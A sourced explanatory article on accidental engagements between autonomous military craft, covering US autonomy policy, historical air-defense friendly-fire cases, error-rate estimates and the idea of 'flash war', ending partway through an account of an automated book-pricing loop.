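# Unintended Clashes Between Autonomous Military Systems and Rules to Prevent Them

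## Autonomous platforms and what counts as an unintended engagement

An unintended clash between autonomous military systems is an exchange of force that begins when uncrewed craft or software agents of rival states meet, without a decision by either government to fight. Navies have long worried about such clashes between crewed craft. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on how their warships and aircraft should behave when they met at sea. Many of the craft that meet today are uncrewed, and engineers program months in advance some of the decisions that a captain once made on the spot.

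An invented case introduces most of the terms. Two rival states each keep a small, armed, uncrewed patrol boat near a disputed reef. A sailor ashore steers boat A over a satellite link. Boat B steers itself along a patrol route, and its gun fires on attackers automatically, though an officer at a distant console can order it to stop. One night A's link drops for forty seconds. Its software takes over and steers for home at high speed, on a course that happens to lead straight toward B. B's software classifies a fast, approaching craft as an attacker, and the gun fires before the officer understands what is on the screen. A's software registers hits and returns fire. When the link comes back, the sailor finds one boat burning, and the two governments begin asking each other what they intended.

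### Who is in control

Both boats are uncrewed systems, meaning that they have no person on board, however they are steered. A was remotely piloted until its link dropped, with a person controlling its movements and its weapon. For the next forty seconds it was autonomous, choosing its actions without further human input. B was autonomous the whole time, under supervision.

The US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, although software may track them and time the shot. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives today's precision-guided weapons as the everyday example. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with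 no further intervention by an operator. The difference can be small. An officer who aims a weapon at one particular flotilla has selected a specific group, but if the officer tells it to attack any boat of a certain type, the weapon selects its own targets and is therefore autonomous.

Supervised weapons fall on the autonomous side of that line. The supervisor can veto an attack, but how useful that veto is depends on how much time there is to use it. Horowitz also notes that, contrary to common belief, US policy does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. The directive instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

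Not everyone accepts these categories. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still picture a drone or missile when they read the definition and overlook the software that fuses sensor data and assigns targets to many drones at once. They consider this software a weapon system in its own right once it can select and engage targets without an operator. This matters for clashes between states because a fault in shared targeting software could misdirect a whole group of craft.

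An observer on a passing ship can't see any of this, because autonomy is mostly a matter of software. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, points out that an autonomous weapon and a remotely piloted one are likely to look essentially the same. The hull, antenna and gun can be identical, and the same boat can change modes mid-voyage, as A did. Behavior is a poor guide too, since an autopilot and a sailor can both hold a steady course. But the observer needs to know whether a person is in control. When a crewed warship cuts across another's bow, the other captain can assume that someone chose to do it and can radio that person to object. The same maneuver by an uncrewed boat might be a signal from a government or a bug, and there may be nobody to answer the radio.

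### The American definition and its point of view

According to the glossary of Directive 3000.09, an unintended engagement occurs when the US military, in one of its operations, uses force against people or things that its commanders or operators did not mean to target. The definition also covers collateral damage that exceeds the limits set by the law of war, the commander's intent and the rules of engagement (a military's orders on when its forces may use force).

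This wording dates from January 2023 and may not last. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks a rapid rewrite could pose to American troops and allies, and asked what would offset those risks if the new text cut testing short. The deadline fell in early September, and 谭 (2026) reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that Washington had still not published a new version late that month.

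The definition is written from the American point of view, since it refers only to the intentions of American commanders and operators and to American operations. That is natural in an internal safety policy, whose purpose is to stop US weapons from hitting the wrong thing. The same is true of the safety standard. The department explains that reducing failures means bringing unintended engagements down to "acceptable levels" while the mission still succeeds, and does not mean "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The department decides which levels are acceptable, and a rival whose boat is hit has no say in the decision.

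The directive also leaves out much of what happens when two states' craft meet. It does not apply to cyber capabilities or to unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone that strays into a rival's formation and draws fire. It requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but it exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against other equipment. Those weapons still need ordinary testing and legal review. If boat B belonged to the US Navy, its gun would probably qualify for the exemption.

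For encounters between states, the definition needs to be widened to cover any use of force against people or objects that the responsible commanders or operators, whichever state they serve, did not intend to attack. B's opening shots fit this definition. A's reply is harder to classify, because A's commanders did intend their boat to shoot back at an attacker, and a human gunner who did the same would call it self-defense. A fight that neither government wanted can therefore consist of one unintended engagement followed by a series of intended ones, and counting only the mistaken shots would miss most of the damage.

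### Neighboring cases

A collision is not an engagement, since nobody has used force, although a collision between armed boats at a disputed reef may cause just as much anger. Friendly fire fits the wording of the American definition, because no American commander means to hit American troops, and it may have the same technical causes as an unintended attack on foreign forces. The difference is that no foreign government has to decide whether the attack was meant as a message.

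Deliberate harassment does not count as an unintended engagement. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft interfered with an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea and then collided with it, and the drone crashed in international waters. Even if the pilot did not mean to hit the drone, the interference was intentional. CNAS doubts that any agreed code of conduct would have prevented the incident.

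An attack can also go as ordered and have results nobody foresaw. For example, a commander might destroy the intended radar station without expecting the rival to mistake the strike for the start of an invasion. The American definition slightly blurs the distinction between such attacks and unintended engagements, because it counts excessive collateral damage as unintended even when the main target was the right one.

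### Three hard cases

Suppose a drone has orders to attack any craft that approaches above a certain speed, and it fires on a rescue boat, a situation its commander never imagined. The drone has worked exactly as programmed, but the attack still counts as an unintended engagement. Although the commander intended attacks on fast-approaching craft in general, the definition concerns particular persons and objects, and he did not intend to attack this boat or the people in it. The directive's account of "failure" supports this reading, because it lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes, along with coding errors and malfunctions. A weapon can therefore pass every test of whether it follows its program and still produce an unintended engagement.

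A spoofed drone, one deceived by an adversary's false signals, is harder to classify. Spoofing, decoys and cyberattacks all appear in the same list of causes, so if false signals lead an American drone to fire on a Chinese ship, the Pentagon would class the event as an unintended engagement. Yet whoever sent the signals may have intended that result, which would make the event an attack by the spoofer as well as a mistake by the drone's owner. The ship's crew cannot tell which it is facing. A hijacked drone fits the definition even less well. The glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, which taken literally would include the hijacker, who did intend the engagement. Elsewhere the directive mentions interference by "unauthorized parties" as a danger separate from unintended engagement, and that seems the better way to treat hijacking. The responsible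 commanders and operators are those of the state accountable for the weapon.

Under this definition, whether an attack was unintended depends on what the commanders intended when the weapon fired, even if their government later calls it an accident. The definition is sound, but it is close to useless to a rival trying to recognize an unintended engagement during a crisis, because the rival has no access to the commanders' intent. Autonomy adds to the problem by making it easier for a government to falsely claim an accident and harder to prove a real one. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a draft defense bill would require autonomous weapons to keep records of their target selection data and logic, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses. Those records would help American investigators distinguish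 accidents from ordered attacks, but they would persuade Beijing only if Washington shared them and Beijing believed they were genuine.

### Kinds of escalation, and a risk that rivals share

Escalation is separate from the incident itself, and strategists distinguish three kinds. Accidental escalation starts from an accident or other unplanned event, such as B's opening shots. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a deliberate act, such as the strike on the radar station, provokes a reaction that the side that took it did not foresee. Deliberate escalation is a knowing choice to raise the level of violence. One episode can involve all three. For example, a machine misfires, the other side responds with a strike it considers modest, and the first government decides that it must win.

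Confidence-building measures are steps to lower the risk of unwanted conflict without limiting arsenals. CNAS lists the traditional forms: exchanging information, exchanging observers or inspections, "rules of the road" for forces that meet, and restraints on military operations and readiness. Most are political commitments that need no treaty ratification. States usually start with measures that are easy to agree on and extend them later.

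Such measures help states coordinate when they want to avoid a fight, but do little against a state that wants one. India and China had several agreements to reduce tension along their border, but deadly clashes still broke out there in 2020. CNAS suggests that the agreements may have saved lives even so, because troops without firearms at hand fought with fists and clubs. A broken agreement may also be worse than none, because a government in a crisis can treat the breach as grounds for retaliation.

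Rivals share the risk of an unintended engagement because either side's software can start the fight, both sides would suffer from it, and neither can remove the danger by improving only its own machines. China's safety depends partly on how well the United States tests its systems, and vice versa. CNAS finds that both sides want to avoid such a clash, for different reasons. The United States benefits from the existing order and wants to avoid a needless conflict that would upset it, while Chinese military doctrine stresses "effective control" of a crisis, which an accidental war would destroy. The two governments can still disagree about everything else, including who owns the water where an incident occurs. CNAS expects that an incident would most likely happen close to China, where Beijing would tend to see a trespass and Washington a challenge to freedom of navigation.

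### How many there are

Uncrewed systems are used most heavily in the war between Russia and Ukraine. CSIS estimates that Ukraine has around 400 types of drone and uses up hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Drones fly about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. In October 2025, Russia launched roughly 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles.

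Most of these machines still depend on people. A strike by a single small drone typically requires three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to attack. Bondar and Mande maintain that no one has yet fielded a craft that can be given only a goal and do the rest itself, from planning the route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest. A few pages later they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, so even specialists evidently find it hard to apply the threshold consistently. Directive 3000.09 sets a lower bar, requiring only that a weapon select and engage targets itself. CNAS judges that Israel's Harpy, a munition that loiters in the air before attacking, and the US Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile probably already meet some governments' definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon.

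The American build-up is recent and very fast. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion, some 240 times as much, though this money has only been requested. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across all the services (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is not yet fully established. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memorandum that calls for a commander to be nominated by 7 January 2027 and a first operating capability by 1 October. The command needs legislation, but if Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

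Far fewer public figures are available for China. CNAS considers China and the United States leaders in AI and uncrewed systems, and reports that both have made uncrewed craft a focus of their plans for future aircraft and ships. It expects a growing share of these craft to be autonomous between 2029 and 2039, partly because each military is likely to attack the other's communications in a war, and a remotely piloted boat is of little use without its communications link.

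## How a single system comes to attack the wrong thing

In the reef example, boat B opened fire because its software mistook a boat racing home for an attacker. All weapons, crewed or not, go through roughly the same steps: a sensor detects an object, software or a person classifies it, someone or something decides to attack, and the weapon leaves its launcher. The best evidence on how these steps fail comes from air defense, where American forces have used heavily automated weapons since the 1980s. Most of the cases are friendly fire, and they are useful because a military that hits its own aircraft can question both crews, which it can rarely do after a clash with a rival.

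### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. An operator must authorize each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and then a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members in all.

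Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes both cases in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's IFF ("identification friend or foe") transponder should have identified it as friendly by answering a coded radio query, but US Central Command found that the transponder was faulty. The command's statement, quoted in Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, added that the Patriot crew had fired "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement".

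Commanders then wanted a second check before any further shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. This arrangement was in place when the F/A-18 was lost. Electromagnetic interference produced a radar track that the system classified as a ballistic missile, though no missile existed. The officer directing the battalion gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. He did not know, or forgot under pressure, that the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so his order amounted to an order to fire. The first available launcher fired an interceptor, which switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight to search for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

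An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Bad data and broken links

Accidental interference caused the phantom missile, but a weapon can get a false picture in many other ways. Many newer systems classify objects by machine learning, which finds patterns in example data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) warns that such systems are often unreliable outside the conditions their training data covered, and that militaries have little data on rare events or on how an adversary will behave in battle. For example, a classifier's training data may include thousands of patrol boats but none that are on fire or towing a life raft.

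The software may give no warning when it cannot identify an object reliably. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes an experiment in which image classifiers identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with over 99.6 percent confidence. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but a confidence score still measures only how well an image fits the patterns a network has learned. An operator who relies on that score therefore has no independent check on the identification.

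Adversaries can also cause the error deliberately, either by spoofing or by exploiting a system's predictable reactions. Scharre calls the second method "behavioral hacking", and it requires no access to the system's software. For example, a rival who noticed that boat B fires on anything fast and close could send an empty speedboat to draw its fire.

Jamming hides a signal in noise. A jammed radar may miss a real object, and a craft with jammed satellite navigation may end up on the wrong side of a boundary. Jamming the data link cuts off the operator, who can then no longer veto an attack. Engineers must therefore decide in advance what a craft does when its link fails, and every choice has a drawback. A boat that stops may drift into a rival's path, and one that heads for home may charge straight at somebody, as boat A did. A boat that continues its mission is following orders that nobody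 can withdraw.

### The Vincennes: accurate data, wrong belief

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf after mistaking the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The attack killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The ship's Aegis combat system combined a powerful radar with computers and missiles.

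The ship's Aegis system tracked the airliner correctly. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found from the ship's tapes that the aircraft was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian IFF code. The misidentification began when an operator aimed an IFF query at the airport, which civilian and military aircraft shared. The query window did not follow the airliner automatically. It probably picked up a military code from another aircraft on the ground, and the operator reported the airliner as an F-14.

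After that, the crew fitted new information to this belief. A petty officer called out that the aircraft was descending fast, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed this on without checking his own display, and later explained that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress rejects data that do not match the story they expect. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of the threat.

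The equipment did contribute. The ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history written for the US Navy, adds that the computer changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to an American jet descending toward its carrier far away. When the captain asked about the old number, he received an accurate report on the jet instead of the airliner. The official inquiry attributed the false reports of a descent mainly to stress, but Cox's account traces at least one of them to the change in track numbers.

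Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. The general in charge of Central Command thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it was decisive. The investigating admiral concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the combat system's data alone. His conclusion is the best evidence that more automation can prevent a wrongful attack.

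### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

Hawley considers automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, a major cause of the Patriot shootdowns. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army was so pleased with Patriot that it came to rely on automatic mode, while giving crews less training and staffing the consoles with less experienced people. Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper. Twelve years later, a member of the team investigating the shootdowns told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

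The general in charge of the Army's air defense center described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails. When it does fail, they first have to work out what is going on, and they may run out of time to veto its action. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The label "supervised" is therefore a poor guide to how much control a person has.

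The crew of the Vincennes made the opposite mistake, trusting their display too little and believing one another instead. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, which had a less advanced radar, correctly judged the contact to be an airliner, but he trusted the cruiser's Aegis system too much. According to Cox, he kept his judgment to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture.

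A general instruction to trust the computer more, or less, would have prevented some of these errors and encouraged others. Operators need to know when a particular system is likely to be wrong, and Hawley thinks they can learn this only through long practice with difficult cases. The Army changed its training after 2003, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of Patriot software.

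### Recent cases

On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea for cruise missiles and fired at them. One of its missiles destroyed a jet, whose two aviators ejected, and the other deactivated before reaching its target. The Navy published its findings a year later. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had repeatedly dropped out, and identification friend or foe (IFF) displays were stale or missing, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new watch had just come on duty and did not know about the IFF fault.

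People were supposed to be the safeguard here, but they reacted slowly. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", yet the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) notes that the Navy also spent $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, so it evidently did not blame the crew alone.

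The war with Iran brought more cases in 2026. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of three American fighters in March to Kuwaiti air defenses. But The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot them down. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quoted a preliminary finding that an American F-16 went down near the strait on 4 December after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Officials have not blamed automation for either event. If the early accounts are right, both are part of the record of human error against which any autonomous weapon has to be judged.

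### Rules that no longer fit

A malfunction, such as the phantom missile of 2003, is a departure from the design. Large programs always contain some faults, though most never matter. Scharre cites 0.1 to 0.5 errors per thousand lines of code after rigorous testing, or 2,000 to 10,000 errors in the 20 million lines of an F-35 fighter.

The launcher that fired at the F/A-18 correctly followed a rule that suited a different kind of war. Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear attack, almost anything on a missile's path would be a warhead, and waiting could mean losing a city. Over Iraq, by contrast, the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, counted some 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days. With that much traffic, software that mistook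 only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Two of Patriot's eleven actual engagements hit friendly aircraft, and the nine against missiles all succeeded or probably did.

A peacetime confrontation is even harder to reduce to rules. CNAS gives the example of the order "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", which a human captain can follow. The two goals conflict whenever a rival pushes hard, and the order does not specify when one should take priority over the other. A captain can consider that the two countries' presidents are meeting the next day, or that the other ship seems to be looking for someone in the water, but a programmer has to set the rule in numbers months earlier.

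Suppose a patrol boat is programmed to warn any craft within two miles, fire warning shots at one mile and attack at half a mile. A fishing boat with a dead engine and a broken radio could drift through all three limits. A rival who worked out the distances could stay just outside the half-mile limit all day, which would make the claim look hollow, or send a decoy across it to provoke an attack. Programmers can add exceptions for both cases, but not for cases they fail to imagine. CNAS points out that a government using such craft in a crisis limits its own options, because it chose their responses before the crisis began.

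Current language models can read the order, explain the tension in it and propose a sensible way to treat a drifting fishing boat. CNAS's 2021 statement that even the most advanced AI systems had "no ability to understand broad guidance" is therefore no longer true. An autonomous boat carrying a current model would not need a separate rule for every situation, which removes much of the original objection.

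But the commander would then be relying on the model's judgment, which is harder to predict and test than a distance limit. Scharre argues more generally that complex software that can handle more situations is also more likely to surprise its operators. Understanding the order also doesn't help much when the information is wrong. The captain of the Vincennes understood his orders but believed that a fighter was diving toward his ship, and an AI model that received only his crew's reports might have fired too.

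### How often it might happen

Even rare errors can lead to wrongful attacks when encounters are frequent. Suppose armed autonomous craft of two rivals have 5,000 close encounters a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongful fire. The expected number of wrongful attacks is 5,000 × 1/10,000, or 0.5 a year. If the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000, or about 39 percent. With a chance of 1 in 100,000 per encounter, it falls to about 5 percent. These inputs are invented, and nobody has published real ones. The Defense Science Board similarly reasoned that because some 60 Patriot batteries and 41,000 flights created millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, even a very improbable failure could lead to a shootdown.

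Boats that run the same software can't be assumed to fail independently. A flaw in one is present in all of them, and the same conditions can trigger it in each. Scharre recounts that eight F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment suffered total computer failure when they crossed the International Date Line, because testing had missed how the crossing would affect their software.

Suppose the average stays at 1 in 10,000 but all of the risk comes from occasional bad updates. In any given year, there is a 90 percent chance that the software is sound and never fires wrongly, and a 10 percent chance that a flaw raises the probability of a wrongful attack to 1 in 1,000 per encounter. The long-run average is still 0.5 wrongful attacks a year. The chance of at least one in a given year drops from 39 percent to about 10 percent, but the chance of three or more rises from 1.4 percent to almost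 9 percent. A year with flawed software brings five on average. A rival has more reason to suspect a campaign after several attacks within weeks than after a single attack. Human crews can also share a flaw, as the Patriot crews did through their training, but they don't all acquire it at once.

### Whether autonomy could lower the risk

People also attack the wrong thing, so autonomous systems have a low standard to beat. Besides the cases above, *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) reports that American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, and that an Iranian warship hit a support vessel of its own navy in a 2020 exercise, killing 19 sailors. Software does not panic or get tired, and it would not have reported a descent while its own data showed a climb. Scharre accepts that autonomous systems may outperform people under normal conditions.

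An uncrewed boat also has no one on board to protect, so its owner can wait for proof of a threat and at worst lose the boat. The captain of the Vincennes fired to save his ship and the people on it, and the US orders in force in the Gulf in 1988 told commanders that they did not have to be shot at before responding. The lack of a crew helps only if governments order their craft to wait, and they may not if the craft carry expensive equipment or secret software. The exemption in Directive 3000.09 for weapons that defend uncrewed vessels suggests that the Pentagon expects at least some of these vessels to shoot back.

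Scharre worries mainly about how much damage a failure can do before anyone intervenes. A person who has to approve each shot can stop after the first mistake, but an autonomous weapon may keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition, and others with the same flaw may do the same. Judging by the five minutes aboard the Gettysburg, people may be slower to intervene than this comparison implies. Autonomy could therefore make the worst wrongful attacks larger even while making such attacks less frequent.

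Settling the question would require records of how often crewed and uncrewed craft wrongly fire, or nearly do, per encounter and under similar conditions, including jamming. Militaries publish some of their shootdowns but rarely the number of encounters that ended without incident. By a standard statistical rule, showing with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a single error. At 5,000 encounters a year, that would take six years, and the software would have to stay the same throughout. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take sixty years. Simulations can supply far more trials, but only of situations that somebody thought to simulate. The repository of failures and near misses in the draft US defense bill would provide some of the evidence, especially if it also counted uneventful encounters.

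## Flash war: two automated forces reacting to each other

A flash war is an exchange of fire between automated systems that grows before people can stop it. In the reef example, boat A's software returned boat B's fire within seconds, as A's owners intended, and from then on B's software faced a real attacker. A single system's error rate, even if somebody measured it, would cover only the first wrongful shot. After that mistake, both programs may work exactly as designed, so a navy could test its own boat for years without finding the problem.

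### Where the idea comes from

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official now at CNAS, has done the most to develop this idea. His 2016 report drew on "normal accident" theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow illustrated with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to the theory, serious accidents are rare but inevitable in systems that are complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that a failure in one part spreads to the next because there is no slack to absorb it. Scharre applied the theory to individual weapons and to fleets that share a flaw. Two hostile forces whose software reacts to each other's moves are also tightly coupled, although nobody designed them as one system.

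By 2018 Scharre was using the name "flash war", the title of one part of his book *Army of None* (2018). In his Foreign Policy article *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he drew a comparison with the stock market, where trading programs have caused crashes within minutes and regulators contain them with automatic halts. Battlefields have no such halts. The book also quotes Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main professional society for AI research, who thought the military wish to decide faster than the opponent led to "speed of light warfare and speed of light catastrophe".

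A flash war becomes possible when combat moves too fast for human thought to keep up. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, reported that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected combat to reach this point, which they called a "singularity" on the battlefield. She judged that the PLA was probably worried about controlling its machines, but might still take people out of the loop to gain an advantage.

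The American term is "hyperwar". John R. Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, who ran an AI company, used it in a 2017 article about swarms of autonomous weapons that fight on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks, all in real time. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) summarizes the article. The word dates from the Second World War, when it referred to fighting in many theaters at once. Husain and Allen define it by its speed, which comes from automating decisions, and by the ability to take many actions simultaneously. People set broad goals, and machines make thousands of individual decisions without further input.

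Writers often use "battlefield singularity", "hyperwar" and "flash war" interchangeably, but the terms mean different things. The battlefield singularity is a condition in which people can't follow the fighting. Hyperwar is a way of fighting that a government might choose, and in *AI Will Change War*, Allen and Husain (2021) wanted the United States to adopt safer and more explainable AI to keep its competitive edge. A flash war is an event that neither government chose. It could happen long before any singularity, in one encounter between two patrols, if both sides had automated only the decision to return fire.

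Scharre still considers the problem unsolved. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, he again used the example of financial markets, where people cannot intervene within milliseconds. He asked, "How do you end a war that's happening at superhuman speeds?" and said nobody had a good answer. CNAS announced the interview in *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), warning that militaries are "hurtling toward" the singularity.

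### The argument in five steps

The case for taking flash war seriously depends on five claims:

1. Militaries hand quick reactions over to software because they expect the slower side to lose.
2. Each side keeps its software's rules secret, so nobody has tested them against the other side's.
3. Each side's reaction gives the other side's software a reason to react again.
4. The exchange outpaces the people who could stop it.
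5. The result matters beyond the local fight.

Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, described the pressure to delegate by asking how the United States would respond if competitors "go to Terminators" that make faster decisions, "even if they're bad." CNAS describes an "arms race in speed" in which militaries remove people from decisions even though they would rather not. Navies have already done this in ship defense. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, gives the example of Phalanx, a US Navy gun that can find and shoot incoming missiles automatically, because a missile could destroy the ship before a crew member approves the shot.

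Secrecy matters because a navy can practice only against its best guess at a rival's software, and even a correct guess soon goes out of date. Leys points out that both sides keep fielding newer systems, so lessons from an encounter between two old ones may not apply to their successors. He also cites AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go player in 2017. Its games against itself used strategies so unfamiliar that experts described them as "from an alternate dimension". The digital-rights group EFF (2018) overstates the difficulty when it calls the interactions between deployed military systems "impossible to model". Two simple rules for returning fire are easy to model once somebody knows them, but learning the rival's rule is hard.

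The feedback can start before either side fires a shot, when each reacts to a forecast of what the other will do. *The Politics of Speed*, an April 2026 United Nations University essay by Tshilidzi Marwala, describes a hypothetical case in which one side's software estimates a 70 percent chance of enemy aggression and puts its own forces on a defensive footing. The enemy's software detects the change, classifies it as preparation for an attack and triggers a response, which seems to confirm the original estimate.

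The Three Mile Island accident shows why people may be unable to help even when they are present and alert. Thirteen seconds in, several automatic safety devices had acted, one cooling valve was closed when it should have been open, and another valve was stuck open. A repair tag covered the indicator light for the first valve, and the light for the second had failed. No enemy was trying to deceive the operators, but they still took eight minutes to discover the first problem and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the second. Some of what they did in the meantime was wrong in hindsight.

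The claim about wider consequences depends on the people who decide whether to go to war. They have some time to think after a local exchange ends, and the evidence about their behavior comes more from past crises than from software.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in a little over half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large companies, was already down more than 300 points at 2:42 p.m. and then lost about 600 more in five minutes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's essay *Preventing a flash war* puts the five-minute fall at over 9 percent, but 9 percent was roughly the day's total loss by then.

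*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every trade to study the E-mini futures market, where the crash began. E-mini futures are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to the regulators' report, which the paper quotes, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

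High-frequency trading firms, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts. They did not want to hold them for long, so they resold them, often to one another. The combined net holdings of all the short-term intermediaries, fast and slow, never exceeded 6,000 contracts. In one 14-second stretch, the regulators found, the high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. All this trading counted as volume, and the selling program was set to sell faster as volume rose.

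By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it had almost recovered. Meanwhile, the damage had spread to individual shares and funds, where more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

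The crash is good evidence that automated systems can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted, even in a regulated market, but weaker evidence for a spiral of retaliation. Leys repeats the claim that trading programs cause such crashes through a "tit-for-tat" sell-off, but Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders behaved much as they had on the three days before. The main causes were a huge seller that ignored the price and a shortage of buyers. American authorities also blamed a trader near London who had used software to place large orders that he planned to cancel. If they were right, deception made the crash worse, as spoofing could worsen a military encounter.

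### The $23 million book

A smaller case from 2011 fits the military argument better because two programs reacted to each other. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992, were on sale at Amazon for more than $1.7 million each. He watched the page and worked out both sellers' rules, which he described in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011). Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its competitor, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and wanted enough margin to buy one if an order came in.

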